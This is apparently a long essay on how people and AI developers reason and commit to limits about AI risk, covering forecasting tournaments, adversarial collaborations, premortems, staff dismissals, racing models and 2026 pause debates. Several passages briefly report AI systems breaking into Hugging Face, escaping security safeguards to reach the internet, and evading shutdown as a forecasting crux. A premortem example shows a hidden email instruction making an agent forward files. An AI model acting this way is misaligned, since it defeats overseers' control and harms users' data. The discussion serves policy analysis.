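The World Bank staff who misread a table about the minimum wage were taking part in a version of an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues. In the original, the researchers gave 1,111 Americans a table of the same kind, in which the obvious answer is wrong. Some participants saw results for a skin cream, and others saw changes in crime in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

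People who were good with numbers did better than others at reading the table about a skin cream. With the table about a handgun ban, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. People whose side the handgun data favoured were more likely to read the table correctly, by about 25 percentage points among those with weak number skills and about 45 points among those with strong skills. Kahan called this motivated numeracy, and his explanation is that skilled people keep calculating until they find the mistake if they dislike the obvious answer, but stop if they like it.

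Checking an unwelcome result more closely is reasonable when it contradicts a lot of good earlier evidence. The claim that numerical skill makes politically motivated reasoning worse is also in doubt. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand studied a large representative sample of Americans in 2023 and found no association between the two. It is safer to conclude only that numerical skill doesn't reliably protect people from such reasoning. A committee on AI still needs members who can read a table, but it shouldn't expect their skill to settle an argument in which they have already taken sides.

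### Four months of argument about extinction

The 2022 tournament, whose participants underestimated AI progress, also tested whether they could persuade each other. Experts on AI began and ended it far more worried than superforecasters. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was about 3%, compared with the superforecasters' 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% and 1%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid for persuasive arguments and the most active participants had months to hear them.

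Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants were boundedly rational and looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions, where no result would soon show them wrong. They report as evidence that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

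The second finding looks like an error, because the worried participants were wrong about something the organisers could measure. The first is harder to interpret. Two people can agree about AI over the next two years and differ about 2100 without either being biased, if they disagree about what happens once AI surpasses humans. The organisers also found that participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk, but someone can be good at predicting what others think about AI without knowing much about AI.

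Even perfect reasoners may fail to converge if they start far apart. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried expert puts it at 25%. Both then learn of something that is ten times as likely to happen if the world is heading for catastrophe than if it isn't. Under the rules of probability, each should multiply their odds by ten, which takes the sceptic to 1% and the expert to 77%. The gap between them grows from 25 to 76 percentage points, although both used the evidence correctly.

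The format may also have made persuasion harder. Participants who commented below the institute's announcement recalled having mostly anonymous teammates and waiting a week or more for a reply. One suspected that strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. Besides expertise, the teams differed in their ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

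### Sceptics and worried experts, face to face

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and more contact between participants. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks with 11 worried experts. They read background material, debated online and on video calls, and tried to work out why they disagreed. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median worried participant put in 31.

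| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI outperforms humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of at least one of several terrible outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

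The worried experts' estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, fell from 25% to 20%. Much of this drop had a cause other than persuasion. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that six of these experts lowered their estimates, and three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

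Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. But a reader of the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the worried group's view omitted at least its first point, that survival requires many things to go right.

Different expectations for the next few years explained little of the disagreement either. Participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair, learning the answer would on average narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly informative question with a sceptic at 1% who would move to 0.4% if an event didn't happen and to 3.4% if it did, which is still far below the worried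 group's estimates.

The sceptics and the worried experts disagreed most about the more distant future: how soon AI would far surpass humans in every field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts began from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out others. The worried experts also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

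Another reader of the summary suggested how to check whether this last difference is a bias. If the worried experts trust long arguments on most subjects, they have a general view about evidence, which may be right or wrong. If they trust such arguments only about AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they are attached to. The researchers would like to run such a test on other topics. Sceptics could take it too, by saying whether they are equally unmoved by long arguments that a technology will be safe.

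With only 22 participants, the project can't show how common these views are. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the research, also helped choose the worried experts. But the project's main finding agrees with *Why They Disagree* (2025), which used an algorithm to map guests' arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast and also found that they disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts rather than morals. However, podcast guests may leave their values unstated, and the surveys on extinction found that the public and people who work on extinction risk differ over how bad extinction would be.

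People often fail to change an opponent's mind, even when data are plentiful. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had done joint research with their critics whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

Policymakers may not need the two sides to agree on a number. Many of the sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." A legislator could ask both groups which precautions would be worthwhile at 1%, and spend less time on whether the true figure is 0.1% or 20%.

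Sceptics also said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds more than theory would. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 demonstrated some of what they had in mind, but not all of it. Asking the same 22 people for new estimates would be an easy way to test whether they update as they said they would, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

### Citizens' deliberations on AI

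Ordinary citizens have deliberated about AI too, mostly about how companies should design products. In October 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum for Meta with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They read balanced briefing material, discussed chatbots in small groups and questioned experts. By the end, their opinions of AI were slightly more favourable, and majorities would let chatbots use past conversations and behave like humans, as long as users were told.

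At a second forum, in October 2024, nearly 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents. They too were willing to let agents remember earlier conversations if users knew about it and could control it.

These participants moved toward accepting AI on conditions, and did not split into hostile groups. But Meta paid for the forums and helped choose the subject, and participants who were asked how a chatbot should behave had little opportunity to conclude that nobody should build it. The results also predate the warnings and break-ins of 2026. They are weak evidence of what citizens would decide after a weekend discussing catastrophic risk, where the facts are far more disputed and organisers would struggle to agree on what a balanced briefing contains.

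### What training achieves

Carey Morewedge and colleagues produced the best-known evidence that training can reduce biases. In two experiments published in 2015, some participants played a computer game and others watched a half-hour video. The games put players in situations that tempt people into errors such as anchoring or looking only for confirming evidence, then gave them feedback and practice. The games reduced the biases by at least 32% immediately afterwards and by at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced them by roughly 19% at both times.

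Researchers measured those gains with questions much like the ones in the training. To be useful to a developer, the training would have to work on decisions that nobody has labelled as tests of bias. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge tested this in 2019 with 290 graduate students, who worked on a business case about whether to enter a car race. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the Challenger, with entering the race corresponding to the failed launch. Students who happened to take the training before the case were less likely to choose to race than students who took it afterwards.

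This is encouraging, but the schedule, rather than random assignment, determined who trained first. Johan Korteling and colleagues reviewed the field in 2021 and found only 12 studies that had measured whether the effects of such training lasted or carried over to other tasks. Only one of these examined carry-over. They concluded that there was too little evidence that training substantially improves decisions in real life.

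The evidence is better for forecasting, because forecasters receive scores. In a tournament funded by American intelligence agencies from 2011, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to training or no training, and to work alone or in teams. The training took less than an hour and taught people to begin with similar past cases, average several estimates and watch for common biases. It improved Brier scores by around 10%, which would lower a score of 0.20 to 0.18, and later analyses found gains of 6% to 11% in each of the tournament's four years. Working in teams also helped, and teams of the best forecasters did better still.

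The same methods failed to bring people's forecasts closer together in 2022, probably in large part because of the kind of question. The teams in the earlier tournament predicted elections, conflicts and economic events, and usually learned the outcome within months. Someone who argued badly lost points, and teammates could see whose advice had worked. Nobody will receive a score for a forecast about 2100 in time to learn from it. Training and teamwork will therefore probably improve organisations' forecasts of next year's AI systems more than their estimates of extinction risk.

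### A premortem before a release

A premortem asks a team to imagine that its plan has already failed and to explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it as a way to make doubts welcome, because the person who finds the worst flaw is doing the exercise well instead of being disloyal. A developer about to release an AI agent that can use customers' email accounts could proceed like this:

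1. The leader gathers people from training, testing, security and customer support, plus someone who has not worked on the agent, and gives them the release plan.
2. The leader says: "It is six months after launch. The release has been a disaster. What happened?"
3. Everyone writes down reasons alone, without talking, for ten minutes. One person might write that a hidden instruction in an email made the agent forward private files, and another that the agent deleted messages and support staff took a week to notice.
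4. Each person reads out one reason in turn until the lists run out. The leader goes last, and nobody argues yet.
5. The team groups the reasons and estimates for each one how likely it is, how much harm it would do and how soon anyone would notice.
6. Someone takes responsibility for each serious reason, and the team writes down what has to be true before launch. For the forwarded files, it might be that testers have failed to steal a file in 500 attempts.

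Having group members write down their views alone before discussion keeps the first speaker from setting everyone's direction. Having them then read those views out in turn brings out facts that only one person knows.

Evidence for the whole premortem procedure is thinner than its popularity suggests. Supporters often say that treating a failure as certain makes people 30% better at identifying the correct reasons for it. The experiment behind this figure, by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington in 1989, found that people gave more reasons for an event when they took it as certain, but it did not check whether the reasons were correct. In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 students evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it in the usual way or listed pros and cons,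 which is an improvement only if they were overconfident before.

A premortem could also lead the team to overestimate a risk, since people tend to think an event more likely once they have imagined it in detail. The team can balance this by repeating the exercise for the opposite decision, imagining that the company held the agent back for six months and that this was a mistake. The reasons they come up with might include customers moving to a less careful competitor. A long list of imagined failures mainly shows how inventive the team is, so the probabilities need separate evidence.

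### Freedom to object

None of these methods works if people keep their doubts to themselves. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants had to say which of three lines matched another after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. They went along with the actors about a third of the time, but made only about a quarter as many errors when one other person in the room gave the right answer. Appointing someone to play the dissenter is a weaker substitute. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that a person who really disagreed led a group to more original thinking than one who had been assigned the role.

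On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation. OpenAI and the three disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called them a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that, according to the company, each of the three researchers had broken policies more than once, and not only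 in dealing with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

The researchers gave their account in social media posts and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak said the company told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his reply, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni said OpenAI objected to too much contact with outside safety organisations and implied a leak of company secrets, which Balesni denies. Wang said the stated reason was access to an executive's email.

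In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni explain that Wang had received the access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported accidentally opening a sensitive email within minutes of doing so. The three also deny leaking information to the press about models that are harder to monitor. They write that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as the work went on, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. They worry that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

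These accounts don't show whether OpenAI punished the three for their views on safety. Two of them had worked on an embarrassing investigation, which is a reason to ask questions, but safety staff who deal with outsiders also have more opportunities to mishandle confidential information. OpenAI has not published the details of the alleged violations. Its silence is weak evidence either way, because a company hiding a bad reason would keep quiet, but so might one protecting confidential material or its former employees' privacy. The researchers know what they did, but they too have an interest in how others see it. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

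The dismissals may make the remaining staff cautious even if the company had good grounds for them. Employees who don't know which conduct led to the dismissals may avoid anything similar, including permitted conversations with an evaluator. The researchers report this fear, but they had already left and offer no survey or count of concerns raised. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had earlier signed a petition for slower development of the most advanced AI, so many staff were willing to disagree in public before the dismissals.

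An anonymous survey could ask staff whether they would report a serious test result that threatened a launch, and whether they know what they may tell an outside evaluator. The number of reports alone would be a poor measure, since a drop could mean either fewer problems or more fear of reporting. To judge the dismissals, an independent reviewer would need the policies in force on the day of each alleged violation, the messages in question, and records of how OpenAI had treated other employees who did the same.

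Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would be useful whichever account is true. They should specify what employees may share, who can approve exceptions and how quickly, and they should protect anyone who asks first or promptly reports a mistake. A tester would then know before a release meeting what they could safely say, and the company could enforce confidentiality without leaving other staff unsure of what is allowed.

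## Keeping to limits once they are set

A developer or government that has agreed on a limit still has to keep to it when a more capable AI system could bring money, cures or military power. Psychologists and philosophers have studied this problem mostly in individuals, as weakness of will, which means acting against one's own judgement of what is best.

### Willpower and precommitment

People can give in to a temptation without learning anything that would justify it. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argued that this happens because people discount rewards steeply over a short wait and more gently over a long one. Suppose a hypothetical manager divides the size of each reward by one plus the number of weeks until it arrives. A launch in ten weeks brings 50, and a better-tested launch in 13 weeks brings 100. Today the early launch is worth 50/11, or 4.5, and the later one 100/14, or 7.1, so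 the manager plans to wait. In ten weeks, the early launch will be worth 50 and the later one 100/4, or 25, so the manager will launch early, even though the plan to wait was sincere.

Precommitment means binding oneself now so that a later temptation cannot change the decision. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster analysed it in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). The title refers to Homer's hero, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. For Elster, people bind themselves only if they set up something in the outside world that makes it harder to back out. Merely resolving to do something doesn't count, and neither does a company policy that the company can rewrite. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster decided that he had pushed the comparison between individual self-binding and politics too far, because people who write constitutions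 mostly bind others.

Willpower is a poor way to keep to limits, though perhaps not because it runs out, as psychologists once argued. In 1998, Roy Baumeister and colleagues reported that students who had resisted chocolate and eaten radishes gave up on an impossible puzzle after about 8 minutes, while students who could eat the chocolate lasted about 19. They concluded that self-control draws on a limited supply, an idea known as ego depletion. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested the idea on 2,141 people with a different task and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. A 2021 project with 36 laboratories and more than 3,500 people found an effect of 0.06.

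Arranging the situation to avoid temptation has better support. Angela Duckworth and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned college students either to remove temptations, for example by putting their phones out of sight, or to resist them as they arose. After a week, the students who had removed temptations were more likely to have met their study goals. Marina Milyavskaya and Michael Inzlicht (2017) followed students over a semester and found that those who faced more temptations achieved fewer of their goals, and that the effort they put into resisting made no measurable difference.

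But few people choose to bind themselves. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a chance to put money in a savings account and forfeit it if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% signed up. The offer still raised the share of smokers who passed the test by about three percentage points, and the difference remained at a surprise test after a year.

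A developer's nearest equivalent to putting the phone away is never to train a dangerous model. Once a company has spent a billion dollars on a model and seen what it can do, every day it has to resist the temptation to release it.

### Fear as a guide, and minds unfit for technology

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that when humanity's survival is at stake, people should give more weight to a forecast of disaster than to a forecast of great benefit. He thought that nobody can predict the distant effects of a powerful technology well, and that some errors can't be corrected. He also held that people may gamble with their own lives but not with the existence of everyone, including future people who can't agree to the bet. He called the deliberate use of frightening forecasts a "heuristics of fear".

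The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected to precautionary rules in general on the grounds that every option, including doing nothing, carries risks, so a rule against taking risks forbids everything. Jonas's rule partly avoids this objection because he meant it only for threats to humanity as a whole. But with AI, some people fear that a developer will build an uncontrollable system, and others fear that a dictatorship will build one first if democracies hold back. Someone who takes both fears seriously has to compare their probabilities, which Jonas hoped to avoid.

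Jonas also suspected that an authoritarian government might be better than a democracy at imposing the necessary sacrifices. The Soviet Union's record on biological weapons is a strong reason to doubt this.

In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu traced the problem to human nature. People evolved in small groups with simple tools, and they care most about those close to them and about the near future. They respond weakly to large numbers of victims and feel little responsibility for harm that many people cause together. Modern technology has given such people the power to kill millions, and it is easier to do great harm than equally great good. Persson and Savulescu therefore recommended research into drugs or genetic changes that would make people more altruistic and fair, alongside moral education.

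John Harris, a British bioethicist, replied that such treatments could take away the freedom to do wrong, and that people need better reasoning more than different feelings. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argued that institutions can change behaviour a great deal without changing biology, since people with the same evolved psychology abolished slavery and came to care about foreigners and animals. The candidate treatments are also unpromising. The hormone oxytocin was once a leading candidate, but Carsten De Dreu and colleagues found in 2011 that Dutch men who inhaled it favoured their own group more.

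Persson and Savulescu's diagnosis fits the experiments about birds and oil ponds, in which making the problem a hundred times larger hardly changed how much people would pay. Their remedy would come far too late for decisions about AI, and even if a treatment gave every executive perfect self-control, a problem unrelated to weakness of will would remain.

### Careful racers

A smoker who resists a cigarette gets the benefit, but a developer that holds back a dangerous model may lose customers to a rival that releases a similar one, and the public may face the danger anyway. Even when each member of a group acts on its best judgement, the group's actions can therefore lead to an outcome that none of them wants.

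Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) how competition can lead AI teams to skip safety work. In a simplified version with two teams, making a system completely safe takes ten months, and each month of that work a team skips adds ten percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. The first team to finish wins. Each team values its own safe victory at 100, the other's safe victory at 50, and a catastrophe at 0. One team leads by a month, and both know it.

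Suppose the leader plans six months of safety work. The other team can win by doing slightly less than five, which gives it about a 50% chance of a safe victory, worth 50. Letting the leader win is worth 60% of 50, or 30. The other team will therefore cut its safety work, and the leader has to cut its own to stay ahead. The cutting stops when the leader does two months. The other team would then have to cut to one month to win, which is worth 10, and it gains nothing by doing so because letting the leader win is worth 20% of 50, also 10. The result is an 80% chance of catastrophe, even though either team would have done all ten months without a rival.

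| Leader's advantage | Value of the rival's safe victory | Months of safety work | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50 | 2 | 80% |
| 4 months | 50 | 8 | 20% |
| 1 month | 80 | 5 | 50% |

A larger lead makes the race safer, and so does caring less about who wins, which gives some support to Persson and Savulescu's view. Leaders who speak of a rival's victory as a disaster therefore make the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams took more risks when they knew more about each other's capabilities.

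The model leaves out laws, customers who avoid unsafe products, and a second round in which a team could punish the other for cutting corners. Real safety work also sometimes improves a product without delaying it. The 80% figure is therefore not a forecast, but the direction of the pressure seems right wherever companies are closely matched and the winner expects to take most of the prize.

### One mistake in ten

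A group can fail even without rivalry. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) described the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step that affects everyone. Suppose ten developers each have a similar model and separately decide whether to publish its weights, the numbers that anyone would need to run it. Publishing would be a mistake, but each developer has a 5% chance of deciding to do it. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 40%.

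The result depends on the errors being independent. If all ten developers rely on the same flawed test, they will tend to err together, and the chance that someone publishes could be as low as 5%. Cutting each developer's error rate to 1% would lower the chance that any of them wrongly publishes to about 10%. Letting the majority decide would lower the risk much more, since at least six of the ten would wrongly vote to publish only about three times in a million.

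The curse can also block good projects. If ten agencies can each veto a useful medical system, and each has an independent 5% chance of doing so wrongly, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in such a position ask what the others have decided and give that some weight before acting alone.

### Three attempts at restraint

People often say that nobody has ever held back a useful technology. The record is more mixed than that.

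In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for experiments expected to be more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health turned these rules into guidelines in 1976, and later relaxed them as the experiments proved safer than many had feared.

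The moratorium was short and covered a few clearly described experiments. Few laboratories could do them, most depended on public grants, and hardly any industry was waiting to sell the results. Scientists who waited could also expect to start again soon.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned a whole class of weapons. The United States had given up its own in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president admitted the leak only in 1992.

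The treaty had no inspectors, so a Soviet official who suspected the Americans of cheating couldn't check, and one who wanted to cheat had little to fear. The treaty still had some effect, since most countries never built such weapons, though many may not have wanted to.

Human reproductive cloning is the best example of lasting restraint, though people have had little reason to try it. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned cloning people, and no one has produced a confirmed human clone. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, so trying the same with people would have meant many failed pregnancies and sick children. Couples who want a baby usually have better options, and a country with clones would gain no advantage over one without them.

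Scientists faced a stronger temptation with gene editing, and one of them broke the limit. Leading scientists had called it irresponsible to edit the genes of embryos meant for pregnancy, but in 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. Nearly every other scientist who could have done it had refrained. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, which may deter others but couldn't undo the experiment.

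Limits have held when people had little to gain by breaking them, when few people could break them, or when others would notice. Frontier AI could bring enormous gains, but only a handful of companies can build it. Outsiders can see the data centres but not what happens inside them. Frontier AI is therefore somewhat like recombinant DNA in 1974, but more like biological weapons.

### The 2023 letter

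The March 2023 open letter called for a pause that was public, verifiable and joined by all the key developers. It received more than 30,000 signatures but included no way to make anyone comply. Elon Musk signed it and launched an AI company, xAI, the same year.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks the proposal made little sense at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he asks what developers would have done with the extra time, since the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone well. He compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

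He has a point about laboratory research, though he also runs one of the companies that didn't pause. Governments could have used six months to hire inspectors or draft laws, neither of which requires a dangerous model. Precommitment also works best before the temptation is strong. A pause is easiest to agree on early, when it seems least useful, because by the time everyone can see its use, companies have hundreds of billions of dollars at stake.

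### Thresholds and the clauses that loosen them

Developers have mainly answered the demand for restraint with if-then commitments. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the danger thresholds or had the required safeguards. In February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company dropped its pledge to stop training if it couldn't be certain that a model beyond a set threshold would be safe. An executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

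Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says the policy was never really an irrevocable commitment, because it always allowed for changes if other developers didn't make similar commitments, though he accepts that Anthropic let people think otherwise. He also says a voluntary pause wasn't a main goal when he helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He wanted them to push companies to build safeguards faster and give regulators something to copy.

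Karnofsky gives an example of a threshold that worked in this way. Anthropic wanted to make it hard to trick its models into helping with biological or chemical weapons, which required work from many departments with other priorities. Because the policy made this an official goal, staff built and maintained filters, and he believes they would have achieved less without the policy.

Karnofsky also explains why he no longer trusts a single line between safe and dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stronger protections because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no convincing evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped while the evidence was this unclear would seem to others to be raising a false alarm. The next set of thresholds seemed to require protection against attacks by states, which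 Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not achieve in time without pausing, perhaps for years.

In his account, staff felt "distortive pressures" on their risk assessments as the company neared those thresholds. If crossing a threshold would halt the business, people have a strong reason to conclude that they haven't crossed it. A strict rule can therefore encourage motivated reasoning about whether the threshold has been crossed, while a loose rule leaves room for it in deciding how to respond. Karnofsky proposes a more flexible policy with published risk reports and outside review, while his critics want someone other than the company to measure the risk.

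Another commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, raises the question of how far Anthropic benefited from people who had relied on the old promises. An employee who joined because of the pledge can't get those years back. Frequent changes also make any promise harder to rely on, and Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 to 3.4 between February and July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

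Other developers have similar clauses. OpenAI may adjust its requirements under the framework it published in April 2025 if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm that the risk has changed, say so publicly, and keep its own protection stronger than the rival's.

Such clauses are reasonable for each company, since holding back alone may only hand the market to a less careful competitor, but when every company has one, the limits are fragile. If each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of loosening its safeguards in a given year, there is a 41% chance that at least one does, and the others can then follow without breaking their word.

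### After Anthropic met its threshold

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, the first big test of the revised policy. The policy does not oblige the company to stop at that point, but Zinner explains that it does call for closer monitoring, with records of critical development work and AI systems that watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and by other AI systems. It also lists tougher measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. In the filing, the company said only that it was evaluating the implications.

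Because Anthropic based its decision on expectations, it could act before the acceleration showed up in test scores. But it didn't say which future models it had in mind or how much faster it expected research to go, so outsiders can't tell whether its declaration that the threshold was met came too early, too late or at the right time.

Twenty days later the company slowed down somewhat. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model until at least January. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, the delay is at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress on protecting the model's weights and improving the model's alignment. The company also paused the general release of new frontier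 models until its filters against misuse improve, and began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving future ones.

The order of events suggests that the threshold contributed to the delay, but Amodei presented the delay as a proactive choice, and Anthropic has published nothing that would settle the matter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) took Anthropic's October share filing to mean that the company would not slow down on its own, and the delay counts against that prediction.

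The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days per model, which would total 12 to 18 months, but he won't adopt the longer wait alone. Häggström replies that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever rivals do.

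He assumes in his calculation that no progress happens during the wait, which he admits is optimistic. Researchers could keep using the previous model, so the real delay would be shorter. Anthropic could still learn from the experiment whether staff follow such a rule and how much of a burden it is for them, which would help a legislator write a longer one.

### Calls to slow down

Company leaders' public views changed quickly in 2026. In January, according to Quartz's summary, Amodei argued that the prize was so great that nobody in the race could be trusted to slow down. By the summer he had signed a request for a controlled slowdown (Siegler, 2026, *What if Anthropic is Right?*). In his September essay he called on the whole industry to slow the pace because AI was speeding up its own development and because, within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents could cause a catastrophe by behaving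 like those that broke into Hugging Face. The break-in therefore changed Amodei's mind, or at least what he was willing to say.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably. The same month, according to Lotz, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

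Karpf welcomes Amodei's criticism of commercial racing but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that keeps competitors in their current order benefits the leader. That is a good reason for someone else to write the rules, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong. Anthropic also gave something up by its own delay. Elster's remark about constitutions applies here too, since a company that asks for a law is mostly asking to bind its rivals.

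In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), the Associated Press contrasted Amodei's words with METR's finding that his company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The contrast is less damaging than it sounds because METR collected its data from mid-August to late October, and much of the work behind those models came before the September essay. A fair test would compare the pace in 2027 with the pace in autumn 2026.

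A sharper dispute is over whether a developer should stop even if nobody follows. Supporters call this policy "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA). Scott Alexander argued against it in autumn 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports a global pause, so the practical differences are smaller than they look. But if a global pause fails, Alexander wants to keep open the option of having the more careful companies race ahead and use their lead to work on safety.

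Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts to openly racing for dominance. Both plans rest on the belief that "we are the good guys". In the racing model, a longer lead allows more safety work, so the plan isn't foolish. But it works only if the leader uses its lead for that work, and several companies can each believe that they are the careful one.

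Geoffrey Irving describes a middle course in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). One company pauses on its own terms, moves its researchers to alignment and products, and resumes if the others don't follow. This limits the company's possible losses, and a company can define its own pause more easily than an industry can agree on a common one. Irving admits that a conditional pause has a weakness, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether rivals were responding, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

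In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a complete stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they could not. That change of view would depend largely on the people who have the most to lose from it.

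### The antitrust problem

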